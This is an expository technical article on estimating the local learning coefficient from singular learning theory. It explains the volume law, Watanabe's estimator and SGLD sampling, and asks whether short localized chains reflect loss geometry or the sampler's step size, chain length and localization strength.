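# Do short localized SGLD chains measure the local learning coefficient or their own dynamics?

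## What the learning coefficient is and how an SGLD chain estimates it

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, is a number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss function around one setting of its weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Roughly, each direction in weight space that the data constrain adds one half to λ, and a weakly constrained direction adds less. When λ is low, many nearby settings of the weights would achieve almost as low a loss.

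Researchers use the LLC mostly to follow training, where changes in it mark stages of learning in small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) lists applications to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model of 9 billion. Nobody can compute λ exactly for networks like these, so the published figures are estimates from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes thousands of noisy optimisation steps from the trained weights and records how far the loss rises. The estimate depends on the step size, the number of steps and other settings that are not part of the definition of λ. Researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the network and how much from the procedure.

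### Volume near a minimum

The weights of a network with d weights form a point w in d-dimensional space. The loss L(w) is the average of −log p over the data distribution, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct output. Training uses the empirical loss L_n(w), which is the average over n examples. A local minimum w* is a point where no nearby point has lower loss. The minimum is non-degenerate if the loss curves upward in every direction away from w*, and degenerate if the curvature is zero in some direction. Minima of neural networks are usually degenerate. For example, if two successive layers have no nonlinearity between them, doubling the weights of one and halving those of the other leaves the output unchanged, so a curve of equally good settings runs through the minimum.

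To measure the degeneracy, allow the loss to exceed its minimum by a small amount e, and let V(e) be the volume of the settings near w* that stay within the allowance. Watanabe found the general form of this function for small e, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single parameter:

V(e) ≈ c · e^λ · (−log e)^(m−1) as e → 0

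Here c is a positive constant, λ is the LLC (always a rational number), and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. When m = 1, halving the allowance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the smaller region.

Near a non-degenerate minimum w*, the excess loss is ½(h₁w₁² + … + h_d w_d²), where w_i is the distance from w* in direction i and h_i is the curvature in that direction. The settings with excess loss below e fill an ellipsoid whose half-width in direction i is √(2e/h_i). Its volume is proportional to the product of the d half-widths, and hence to e^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvatures affect only c. Making every curvature a thousand times larger leaves λ unchanged, so the LLC is not a measure of sharpness in the ordinary sense. If the loss does not change at all along a direction, the region's width in that direction does not shrink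 with e, and the direction adds nothing to λ.

Degenerate minima have different exponents. The loss w₁²w₂² has zero curvature in every direction at the origin, but its low-loss region still shrinks as the allowance e decreases. The region where w₁²w₂² < e, or equivalently |w₁w₂| < √e, is a cross with arms along the two axes. Inside the square from −1 to 1, its area is 2√e · (2 − log e). The leading term is √e times a logarithm, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For x²y⁴, the same integration gives 8e^(1/4) − 4e^(1/2), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The first two columns of the table give exact areas within that square for four losses of two variables, and the last column shows how much the areas differ at one small allowance.

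| Excess loss | Area below e | λ | m | Area at e = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | πe | 1 | 1 | 0.00000003 |
| (x + y)² | 4e^(1/2) − e | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| x²y² | 2e^(1/2) · (2 − log e) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.004 |
| x²y⁴ | 8e^(1/4) − 4e^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.08 |

The middle rows have the same λ, but their areas differ tenfold because of the logarithm. This matters later because every experiment uses a nonzero e.

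Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities reduces the general case to products of powers like these. In each patch, a suitable change of variables turns the excess loss into a product u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element picks up a factor |u₁^(h₁) · … · u_d^(h_d)| (these h's are exponents, not curvatures). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all variables and patches, and m is the largest number of variables that attain it in one patch. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ of a tiny neural network. In one of his four patches, the loss becomes a²b⁴(c² + 1) in the new variables, with a volume factor |ab²|. The variable b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 and the variable a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. No other patch has a smaller ratio, so λ = 3/4, half of the 3/2 that a non-degenerate minimum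 with three parameters would have.

For most networks, nobody knows how to find the change of variables. The main exception among large models is the deep linear network, a stack of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity. Aoyagi derived the coefficients for these networks in 2024.

Lau and colleagues also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible reparameterization, although the volume V(e) and most curvature-based measures change. The sampling procedure is not invariant in this way, because it relies on Euclidean distance in weight space.

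### From volume to an average loss

Measuring V(e) directly is hopeless in a million dimensions. The usable route goes through Bayesian statistics. There one starts with a prior density φ(w) over parameters and, given n examples, forms the posterior, a density proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nL_n(w)). It puts most of its mass where the empirical loss is low. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total mass before normalisation:

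F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Restricted to a small ball around a minimum w*, it has the expansion

F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The volume law explains why λ appears here. Settings whose excess loss is well above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, so its size is about exp(−nL_n(w*)) times V(1/n), the volume of settings whose excess loss is at most 1/n. By the volume law, V(1/n) is about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm gives the λ and m terms. In a model with only non-degenerate minima, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty for parameter count in the Bayesian information criterion.

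The free energy is still an integral that nobody can evaluate for a large network. Watanabe's theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2013, replaces it with an average. He considers a tempered posterior, proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nβL_n(w)), in which an inverse temperature β below 1 flattens the density. With β = β₀/log n, and under conditions that include a bounded parameter space, he proves that the average of nL_n(w) over this density equals

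nL_n(w₀) + (λ log n)/β₀ + U_n · √(λ log n/(2β₀)) + a bounded remainder,

where w₀ is an optimal parameter and U_n is a random quantity with mean zero. Setting β₀ = 1, subtracting the first term and dividing by log n leaves λ plus an error that vanishes as n grows. Lau and colleagues use this, with the trained parameter w* in the place of w₀, as their estimator:

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

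A rougher argument shows why the average loss is related to volume. Let t = nβ be the effective inverse temperature, and let Z(t) be the integral of exp(−t · excess loss) near w*. As with the free energy, Z(t) behaves like t^(−λ) · (log t)^(m−1) for large t. The mean excess loss under the density is minus the derivative of log Z(t), which comes to λ/t − (m − 1)/(t log t). Multiplying by t gives λ − (m − 1)/log t. The first term extends the equipartition rule from physics, in which each quadratic direction contributes 1/2, to losses that are not quadratic. The second term is a correction that appears only when the multiplicity m exceeds 1, and it shrinks very slowly as t grows.

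The theorem's error terms also shrink slowly as n grows. At a million examples, log n is 13.8, and if the model can represent the true distribution, the random term has a standard deviation of less than 0.19 · √λ. For a λ of 1,000, that is under one percent of λ, which is harmless. The bounded remainder is harder to judge, because the theorem concerns a fixed model as n goes to infinity and does not quantify the remainder for a network with more weights than training examples.

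### The recipe in practice

Watanabe's average runs over a whole parameter space, while the LLC concerns one neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues first write the problem for a small ball around w*, then drop the ball, because confining a sampler to it is awkward, and put a Gaussian pull towards w* in its place. The density to sample becomes the localized posterior, proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²),

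where the localization strength γ sets how hard the pull is. This is a real change to the mathematics. Lau and colleagues show that the estimator now targets the coefficient of the Gaussian-weighted problem, and they conjecture, without proof, that under suitable conditions on γ it equals the LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, state the estimator for a bounded neighbourhood in which w* is at least as degenerate as every equally good point, and they acknowledge that the Gaussian, which extends to infinity, falls outside that theory.

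The difference matters because, for a fixed γ, the pull acts as a prior that is positive everywhere, and its influence on the leading terms disappears as n grows. Exact sampling would then move to whichever minimum has the lowest loss, however far away it is. The pull is weak even at ordinary n. At γ = 1, a common choice, a weight that the data do not constrain has a standard deviation of 1 around its trained value, and trained weights are often far smaller than that. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that draws under standard localization move each weight by several times its magnitude and change the model's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the Gaussian.

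Sampling from the localized posterior is the job of SGLD, which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011. The chain starts at w*. At each step the program draws a minibatch, a random subset of b training examples, and computes the average loss L_b(w) on it and its gradient. It then updates all the weights at once:

w_(t+1) = w_t + (ε/2) · [ −nβ · ∇L_b(w_t) + γ · (w* − w_t) ] + √ε · η_t

The vector η_t has independent standard Gaussian entries, one for each weight. In the square brackets, the first term pushes the weights downhill on the loss, scaled up by nβ, and the second pulls them back toward where they started. The deterministic move is scaled by ε/2 and the noise has variance ε, and this pairing makes the chain a sampler. With full gradients, very small steps, enough time and a loss that behaves well far from the minimum, the visited points would follow the localized posterior, regardless of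 the exact value of ε. This is not guaranteed with larger steps, minibatch noise or a short run. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the known convergence theorems for SGLD require growth conditions that deep linear networks provably violate.

What remains is to average the loss along the chain. Evaluating L_n(w_t) on the full dataset at every step would cost far more than the sampling itself, so Lau and colleagues reuse the minibatch losses, which the program has already computed on its way to the gradient. They throw away an initial stretch, the burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing from its value at w*, and advise running the chain until the loss trace is truly flat, since a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. If the chain has T steps and B of them are burn-in, the figure they report is

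nβ · (average of L_b(w_t) over the last T − B steps − L_n(w*)).

The factor nβ makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 in the baseline loss shifts the estimate by 72. Hitchcock and Hoogland subtract the loss of the first minibatch at w* rather than the loss on all the data, which saves a pass through the dataset but adds that minibatch's noise to the estimate.

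Practice varies on the remaining choices. In their main experiments with ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues ran chains of 2,500 or 3,000 steps at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1, and kept only the last tenth. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists chains of 400 to 2,000 steps, with step sizes from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³. According to Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, researchers also often choose an inverse temperature β other than the originally prescribed 1/log n because the sampler behaves better there. Watanabe's theorem allows this as long as β still falls in proportion to 1/log n, but any positive β meets that condition when n is fixed.

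### Three quantities under one name

Papers tend to use "the LLC" for both the theoretical number and the program's output. At least three quantities are involved, and most of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

- **The true λ** is the exponent in the volume law. It depends on the loss function and the point w*, and on no setting of any sampler.
- **The equilibrium estimate** is the value that the estimator gives with exact samples from the localized posterior. It depends on nβ and γ as well.
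- **The chain reading** is what one finite SGLD run returns. It depends on all of the above and on ε, T, the batch size, the burn-in and the random seed.

In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) draws nearly the same distinctions for a related estimator, which uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean. Cai says the finite-path value approaches the equilibrium value only if the chain mixes, the path grows and the discretisation error vanishes. The equilibrium value, in turn, approaches λ only if the checkpoint is a proper local minimum and the density stays concentrated around it as the temperature falls.

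The gap between λ and the equilibrium estimate exists even for a perfect sampler. On a quadratic loss with curvatures h_i, the equilibrium estimate has a closed form that Ji and colleagues give in slightly different notation:

½ · Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ)

A direction contributes nearly one half to the equilibrium estimate if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), one quarter if its curvature equals that threshold, and almost nothing if its curvature is well below it. With a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, the threshold is about 0.000014. In the true λ, every direction of positive curvature contributes one half, however small the curvature. The equilibrium estimate therefore counts mainly the steep directions, and it approaches λ only as nβ grows without limit.

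Multiplicity further widens the gap between λ and the estimator's expected value at finite nβ. One of Cai's test losses is u²v², with λ = 1/2, and he notes that the appropriate target at nβ = 10,000 is below 1/2. Computing the integral for the mean-loss estimator exactly at his settings, with a Gaussian of standard deviation 2 as the localizing term, gives about 0.43. Raising nβ a hundredfold would increase this only to about 0.45.

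If w* is not a minimum, the estimate can be negative. In the extreme case of a linear loss with gradient g, Cai calculates that the estimator returns −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. This value depends only on the gradient and the settings nβ and γ, not on curvature or a volume exponent.

A finite resolution may also be useful. Chen and Murfet argue that LLC estimates for sequence models are insensitive to the fainter statistical patterns in the training data, and so describe the loss geometry of a simplified data distribution. On their account, the inverse temperature controls how faint a pattern can be and still affect the estimate. This would explain why estimates are stable at parameters that are not strict minima of the true loss. It also means that the stable value is not λ for the full data distribution.

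A short chain's estimate can differ from the equilibrium estimate because the chain has too little time to spread across the localized posterior. In a direction with no restoring force, noise of variance ε at each of T steps spreads the chain to a variance of εT, its diffusion budget. For 3,000 steps at the ResNet18 settings, this is 0.0006, a standard deviation of about 0.024 for each weight. The localized posterior at γ = 1 has a standard deviation of 1 in such a direction, about forty times as large. A chain of this length therefore samples only a small part of the distribution whose average it is meant to estimate. This does no harm if the loss stays flat across the whole distribution, but if the loss rises or falls somewhere between 0.024 and 1, the two estimates will differ. The limited spread might even help, by keeping the chain near w* when the Gaussian pull is too weak to do so.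 Hitchcock and Hoogland regard what determines the "effective support" of such chains, meaning the region they sample in practice, as a central open issue.

An LLC estimate from an SGLD chain can be interpreted in three ways. The first is that it measures geometry, because the sampler, though imperfect, captures the local volume scaling well enough. In support, Lau and colleagues cite the estimates' agreement with the known coefficients of deep linear networks. The second is that the estimate mostly reflects how far the chosen step size, chain length and strength of the pull (γ) allowed the weights to wander, which a flat loss trace does not rule out. The third is that estimates are valid for comparisons at fixed settings, with no claim about their absolute values. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) takes the third view. It found that estimates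 for the same trained model changed log-linearly with γ at each of several step sizes, and it concludes that anyone comparing LLC estimates must hold these settings constant. Lau and colleagues take a similar view of their ResNet18 estimates, which they find useful for comparing models that share a context, although the true values are unknown.

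## The case that the chains measure geometry

The argument that the estimates measure geometry comes mainly from Lau and colleagues. Posterior sampling in neural networks has a poor reputation because no chain can visit all the minima. This is a serious problem for Watanabe's original coefficient, which describes the whole parameter space. Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the sampler would have to find the best minima before it could measure anything. But the local coefficient concerns only the surroundings of w*, where the chain begins. If the chain samples those surroundings properly, the average loss gives λ by Watanabe's theorem.

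Starting at w* also weakens the negative results on convergence. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that a Langevin chain with full gradients diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly. They prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so two layers are enough to make the gradient grow that fast. But the theorem concerns the whole weight space, and a chain that takes small steps near w* may never reach the regions where the gradient is very large. In their experiments, such chains recover local information.

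### From the theorem to the program

Lau and colleagues start from an ideal estimator, (F_n − nL_n(w*))/log n, where F_n is the free energy of a small ball around w*. They make it computable through a series of substitutions, and their argument works only if each one preserves the leading term λ log n.

The best-supported substitution is using the average loss at β = 1/log n in place of the free energy. According to Lau and colleagues, Watanabe's proof carries over to the problem with the Gaussian pull, where both quantities equal nL_n(w*) + λ̃ log n to leading order. They only conjecture that λ̃, the coefficient of the Gaussian-weighted problem, equals λ, though they say all their experiments support this.

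Minibatch losses are correct on average if each batch is independent of the chain's position. Lau and colleagues shuffle the data once and cut it into fixed batches, so the independence is only approximate. Taking the trained weights as w* uses the same data twice, to find the minimum and then to measure around it. They considered this a minor concern and saw no harm from it in deep linear networks.

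SGLD comes without a formal guarantee of unbiased sampling, so Furman and Lau treat its accuracy as a matter for experiment.

### What the theorem requires

The estimator's expected value approaches λ as n grows if the conditions in this table hold. Hitchcock and Hoogland set out these conditions in full.

| Condition | Does practice meet it? |
|---|---|
| The sampled region is a closed, bounded neighbourhood of w* | No. The Gaussian pull extends to infinity. |
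| w* has the lowest loss in that region | Not always. Some chains find lower loss. |
| No equally good point in the region has a smaller λ | Unknown for nonlinear networks. |
| n goes to infinity | No. n is fixed. |
| β = β₀/log n for a positive constant β₀ | Trivially, since n is fixed. |
| All the best parameters in the region make the same predictions, and the mean log-likelihood ratio is at least a constant times its mean square | Yes if the network can represent the true distribution. Unclear for real data. |
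| The log-likelihood ratio is an analytic function of the weights | Not for ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink at zero. |
| The average is exact | No. It comes from a finite chain. |

Lau and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and most of them can be relaxed in particular cases. Violating a condition therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Some violations do have visible effects. In the ResNet18 experiments, some estimates were negative and some chains diverged. Lau and colleagues removed these by hand and report that they were too rare to change the curves. They also depart from their own choice of β in an experiment on a small transformer, where they set β = 1/log 100. Here 100 is the size of a training minibatch, while the training data had about 5 billion tokens.

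The condition about smaller coefficients is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the loss is x²y⁴ and w* is the point (0, 1). Near w* the loss behaves like x², so λ = 1/2. The origin has the same loss, but its coefficient is 1/4. If the sampled region includes the origin, the exact average tends to 1/4 as n grows, which is wrong for w*. At γ = 1 the origin is only one standard deviation from w*, so the Gaussian pull does not exclude it.

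A short chain would do better here. It would stay near (0, 1), spread out fully in the x direction, and return an estimate of about 1/2. The drawback is that the step size and the number of steps would then set the size of the neighbourhood.

### The tuning guide

Lau and colleagues give a guide to choosing the settings, based largely on their experience with deep linear networks. Furman and Lau compare the approach to experimental physics: one gets feedback on the procedure where the value is known, then applies it where the value is unknown. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the sampler has similar difficulties with other networks.

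The guide treats the step size as the most important setting and judges whether a chain is long enough by whether its loss trace flattens. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 percent of each chain in the deep linear network experiments, as they did with ResNet18. If chains diverge or fall into regions of lower loss, the guide recommends keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size gradually, and lengthening the chain so that the trace still levels off. A much larger γ can overwhelm the gradient from the data, making the samples insensitive to the loss.

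Some published runs don't follow this advice. Lau and colleagues used γ = 100 both for the small transformer, with 200 steps per chain, and for an image classifier with 1.9 million weights, with 400 steps per chain.

The guide is explicit about the direction of each error:

- If the step size is too small, the chain may not reach equilibrium, and the estimate is too low.
- If the chain is too short, the estimate is also too low.
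- If the step size is too large, the chain becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or overflows altogether.

Lau and colleagues' position requires a range of settings in which the estimate's dependence on the sampler is negligible, though they do not claim there is none. A flat trace is supposed to show that the chain has run long enough, and an acceptance diagnostic is supposed to show that the steps are not too large.

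Finding this range gets harder as networks grow. For deep linear networks of about 1,000 weights, Lau and colleagues used a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps. For networks of about 100 million weights, they had to reduce the step size to 2 × 10⁻⁸, and they raised the number of steps to 50,000 to compensate. This compensates only partly, because the diffusion budget εT still falls from 0.005 to 0.001. The smaller budget is harmless only if the chain does not need to travel far in directions with no restoring force.

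### What the acceptance diagnostic detects

The diagnostic comes from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that makes the same kind of move as SGLD, with full gradients, and then decides whether to keep it. MALA accepts a move from w to w′ with probability

min(1, π(w′) · q(w | w′) / (π(w) · q(w′ | w)))

where π is the density to sample and q(w′ | w) is the density of proposing w′ from w. With infinitely small steps, a chain at equilibrium would go from w to w′ as often as from w′ to w, and the ratio would be 1. A real step uses the gradient at its starting point for the whole move. If the gradient changes along the way, the forward and backward moves no longer balance, and the ratio moves away from 1. MALA corrects the error by rejecting some moves. Lau and colleagues reject nothing. They suggest computing the acceptance probability on, say, one step in twenty,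 and choosing a step size that keeps its average between 0.90 and 0.95.

A quadratic loss shows what this number responds to. In a direction with curvature h, the localized posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/k, where k = nβh + γ. If w and w′ are now the distances from the minimum before and after a move, the logarithm of the ratio comes to

−(εk²/8) · (w′² − w²)

This shrinks to zero with the step size ε and grows with the square of k, so steep directions dominate it. When many directions contribute, the average acceptance at equilibrium is about 0.90 if the values of (εk)³ add up to 1, and about 0.95 if they add up to 0.25. With 1,000 equally steep directions, for example, an acceptance of 0.90 corresponds to εk = 0.1. The chain's variance then settles at 1/(1 − εk/4) times the correct value, which makes the estimate 2.6 percent too high. In this example, at least, the recommended range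 keeps the step-size error small.

A chain can have an acceptance of 0.95 whether or not it has explored the directions that the data do not constrain. In the same formula, k is just γ for such a direction. With γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, each one adds 10⁻²¹ to the sum, so a billion of them would not noticeably change the acceptance.

The printed instructions also appear to contain a mistake. Lau and colleagues advise increasing the step size "to avoid numerical error" if the acceptance is below the range, and considering decreasing it for efficiency if the acceptance is above the range. Furman and Lau give the same advice. But low acceptance means that the numerical error is already too large, so the step size should be reduced, and the stated reasons make sense only if the two directions are swapped. Anyone who followed the text literally would make an unstable chain less stable and, according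 to the guide, push the estimate further up. The printed formula for q also uses a different convention, in which the step size is half of SGLD's ε.

The diagnostic is needed because an inaccurate estimate can look plausible. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran SGLD on single attention heads of a four-layer transformer, using step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. They warn that when the step is too large, plain SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious sign of trouble. A variant that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient returned invalid numbers instead, which made the failure visible. The true coefficients for this network are unknown, so they compared the methods by how consistent the estimates were.

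One sampler setting may also not suit every network of a given size. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once for each size class of deep linear network, and acceptance varied between networks, with a tail of low values. They caution that estimates for the networks in that tail may be poor.

### Minibatches against full gradients

Lau and colleagues tested the effect of losing the sampling guarantee by running SGLD and MALA on the same problem. The network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty ReLU units each, and ten outputs, for a total of about 800 weights. They drew the true parameter w* at random and used the network's outputs at w*, without added noise, as the labels. The number of examples n ranged from 100 to 100,000. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵ and β = 1/log n. SGLD used γ = 1 and batches of 32 examples, with minibatch losses for both the gradients and the estimate.

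The two methods gave matching estimates at every n. Furman and Lau describe the agreement as almost exact, although both reports show the estimates only in a graph. SGLD needed far less computation on large datasets, as expected, since a full gradient at n = 100,000 uses about 3,000 times as many examples as a batch of 32.

This is good evidence that minibatches did not distort the estimates in this network. Because MALA also corrects for step-size error, the agreement suggests that this error was small too. Lau and colleagues say the comparison puts SGLD at a disadvantage, since it uses noisy losses and gradients while MALA uses exact ones. But the test was easy in one respect, because the labels were noiseless. The network at w* fits every example perfectly, so every minibatch gradient is zero there and remains small nearby. A network trained on real data rarely fits so well, and its minibatch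 gradients differ from one another even at the minimum.

The effect of minibatch noise depends on the settings. At each step, its variance is ε(nβ)²s²/(4b) times that of the noise SGLD injects, where b is the batch size and s² is the variance of a single example's gradient with respect to one weight. For the small ReLU network at n = 100,000, this factor is about 5.9 s², so noisy labels could have made a visible difference. For ResNet18, with 50,000 training images, batches of 2,048 and a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, it is about 0.0005 s². Minibatch noise is therefore not the main concern in the ResNet18 estimates unless single-example gradients are very large.

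The experiment gives much less evidence about chain length. If both chains start at w* and take steps of the same size, they spread through unconstrained directions at about the same rate, so they would agree just as well if both were too short. At a step size of 10⁻⁵, the chains take on the order of 100,000 steps to reach the variance of 1 that γ = 1 allows. Lau and colleagues do not give the number of steps for this test.

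A separate experiment tests whether the estimate, like λ, stays the same under reparameterization. In a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues multiplied one layer's weights by a positive constant and divided the next layer's by the same constant, which leaves the output unchanged. They varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same within its statistical error. To make the experiment feasible, they set the layers' relative step sizes by hand to match the rescaling. When the steps are matched correctly, the new chain retraces the old one in rescaled coordinates, apart from the Gaussian pull. The result is therefore close to guaranteed and adds little evidence about ordinary SGLD, which has no such adjustment.

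### What a flat trace has to mean

The best evidence that the chains measure geometry is that their estimates agree with the known coefficients of deep linear networks. For other networks, the case depends on the loss trace. If a flat trace means that the chain has reached equilibrium in every direction that affects the loss, a well-tuned chain returns nearly the equilibrium estimate. But a trace might also look flat because the loss is still rising too slowly to notice, or because the chain hasn't gone far enough from w* to reach where the loss changes. Neither the acceptance diagnostic nor agreement between two samplers that move at the same speed can rule out these possibilities.

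The guide by Lau and colleagues is inconsistent about the effect of running a chain longer. They write that extra steps will not degrade accuracy, as one would expect if the chain has reached equilibrium around w*. Yet they list a shorter chain among the possible remedies for negative estimates, which occur when a chain wanders into a region of lower loss. In those cases extra steps do degrade accuracy, and stopping early helps keep the chain near w*. The claim that the chains measure geometry can therefore be tested by running the same chain ten times longer once its trace is flat. If the claim is right, the estimate should not change.

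## The case that the estimates record the sampler

The case against the geometric reading is that nobody has proved that a short SGLD chain samples the neighbourhood of w* correctly, and that the estimates change a great deal with the chain's settings. Without a proof, a chain's estimate could differ from the equilibrium estimate without anyone noticing. The sensitivity suggests that the estimates reflect, at least partly, the settings rather than the geometry.

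### Convergence theorems do not cover these losses

SGLD approximates the Langevin diffusion, a continuous process in which a point drifts along half the gradient of log π and receives Gaussian noise at every instant. Here π is the density to sample, the localized posterior. Under fairly mild conditions, π is the stationary distribution of this process. A computer has to take finite steps. With full gradients, the stepwise version is called the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, because it lacks MALA's accept-or-reject test. SGLD is the same algorithm with minibatch gradients.

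A finite step is accurate only if the gradient doesn't change too quickly along it. Many convergence theorems for these algorithms therefore assume that the gradient of log π is Lipschitz, meaning that the gradients at any two points differ by at most a fixed constant times the distance between the points. Hitchcock and Hoogland also discuss theorems that instead require a function V, with bounded second derivatives, such that |∇V|² + |∇log π|² ≤ C · V everywhere for some constant C. Such a V grows at most quadratically with distance, so the gradient of log π can also grow at most linearly.

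Deep linear networks with two or more layers violate both assumptions. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N, because the output is a product of N weight matrices and the loss squares the error. The gradient therefore has degree 2N − 1. It is linear for one layer, so the bounds hold, but at least cubic for two or more, so no constant can bound its growth over the whole weight space.

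Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite proofs that the sampler can fail. Roberts and Tweedie showed in 1996 that the unadjusted algorithm does not converge for a class of densities whose logarithm is a polynomial with degenerate critical points. Mattingly and colleagues gave examples in 2002 where it diverges at any step size. Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved a divergence theorem in 2011 for gradients that grow faster than linearly.

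A network with one weight in each of two layers shows how this happens. Its output is abx, and its loss is a²b² if the target is zero and the inputs have unit variance. Ignoring the noise and the pull, one step multiplies a by 1 − εnβb² and b by 1 − εnβa². If both weights are larger than √(2/(εnβ)), both factors are below −1, so each weight changes sign and grows. The factors then grow in magnitude with each step, and the numbers soon overflow. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a chain that ran forever would eventually land in this region.

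The example supports the usual reply, that a short chain stays near w* and does not reach such large gradients. At the settings Lau and colleagues used for ResNet18, the chain in the example becomes unstable at a weight of about 46, but over 3,000 steps it spreads by only about 0.024. In general, steps overshoot and grow in any direction whose curvature exceeds about 4/(εnβ), which is 4,300 at these settings. A network with millions of weights may reach that curvature much closer to w*, and a few of the ResNet18 chains did diverge.

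Hitchcock and Hoogland make the same reply, but they also say that the success of local measurements is "unexplained" by the global theory. The one local analysis of SGLD they mention, by Zhang and colleagues in 2017, covers how the algorithm escapes from and settles into minima when used as an optimiser, not whether the average loss along a short chain matches the average over the localized posterior. The reply therefore addresses divergence but not accuracy. Small steps and an early stop help keep the chain from diverging, but they also keep it far from the long run in which a convergence theorem would apply.

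### One network, many estimates

The most direct evidence that LLC estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings comes from an appendix to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Cullen, Estan-Ruiz, Danait and Li. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. Cullen and colleagues study it mainly in two-layer networks with quadratic activations that learn addition modulo a prime. To test the sampler's effect, they repeatedly estimated the LLC of the same trained model, changing only γ and the SGLD step size.

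The estimates differed by orders of magnitude. Cullen and colleagues report in a caption that the estimates depend log-linearly on the step size as well as on γ. They present the results as a graph and give no slopes or ranges in the text. They also warn, as general advice, that a very small step may freeze the chain and return an estimate near zero. This would happen whatever the geometry, because the loss barely rises when the weights barely move.

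Lau and colleagues need only a range of good settings, and any wide sweep will include bad ones, so large variation alone would not refute them. A bigger problem for them is that Cullen and colleagues report no flat stretch in the graph, although the estimate should be nearly constant within a good range. There might be a flat stretch outside the values Cullen and colleagues tried. They also don't report which of their settings would have passed the checks on the loss trace and the acceptance probability.

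Cullen and colleagues ran their main experiments far from the limit that defines λ. Their baseline was nβ = 30, γ = 5 and ε = 10⁻⁴, with three chains of 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws each. The training set held 40 percent of the 2,809 possible sums for the prime 53, so n was about 1,120 and the standard choice, nβ = n/log n, would have been about 160. At the baseline values, a direction needs a curvature of 1/6 to contribute even one quarter to the equilibrium estimate. They recommend raising nβ before adding any Gaussian pull, because the pull "changes the target".

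### Whether theory predicts the dependence on γ

Cullen and colleagues consider the log-linear relationship consistent with theory because the volume of parameters grows exponentially as the sampler becomes less localised. This reasoning implies that their estimates rose as γ fell.

The explanation confuses the volume available to the chain with the exponent λ. A weaker pull does increase that volume. In k directions that the data do not constrain, the volume is proportional to γ^(−k/2), which is very large when k is large. But this factor is the same for every loss allowance e, so it changes the constant c in the volume law and not λ. The factor also appears in the integral Z(t) behind the estimator. It does not depend on t = nβ, so it disappears when one differentiates log Z(t) to get the mean loss. Cullen and colleagues' own derivation gives λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ) for large nβ, which does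 not contain γ.

The exact coefficient can depend on the size of the region. *Almost Bayesian* (2025), a paper on the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, points out that using the LLC requires choosing a scale r, the radius of the ball around w*. Enlarging the ball can lower the coefficient by bringing in a more degenerate point, like the origin in the earlier x²y⁴ example, but it cannot raise the coefficient unless a point of lower loss enters. The coefficient would also change in jumps, whereas Cullen and colleagues found a smooth trend, apparently in the opposite direction.

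The dependence on γ must then come from the finite scale of the measurement. For the equilibrium estimate on a quadratic loss, raising γ raises the curvature threshold γ/(nβ), so the flatter directions stop counting toward the estimate. If the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in γ removes the same number of directions, and the estimate falls linearly with log γ. Once γ is far larger than nβ times every curvature, the estimate falls in proportion to 1/γ, which is a straight line on log-log axes. "Log-linear" could describe either pattern. A perfect sampler could also have produced a strong dependence on γ, so this part of the sweep does not show that the chains failed.

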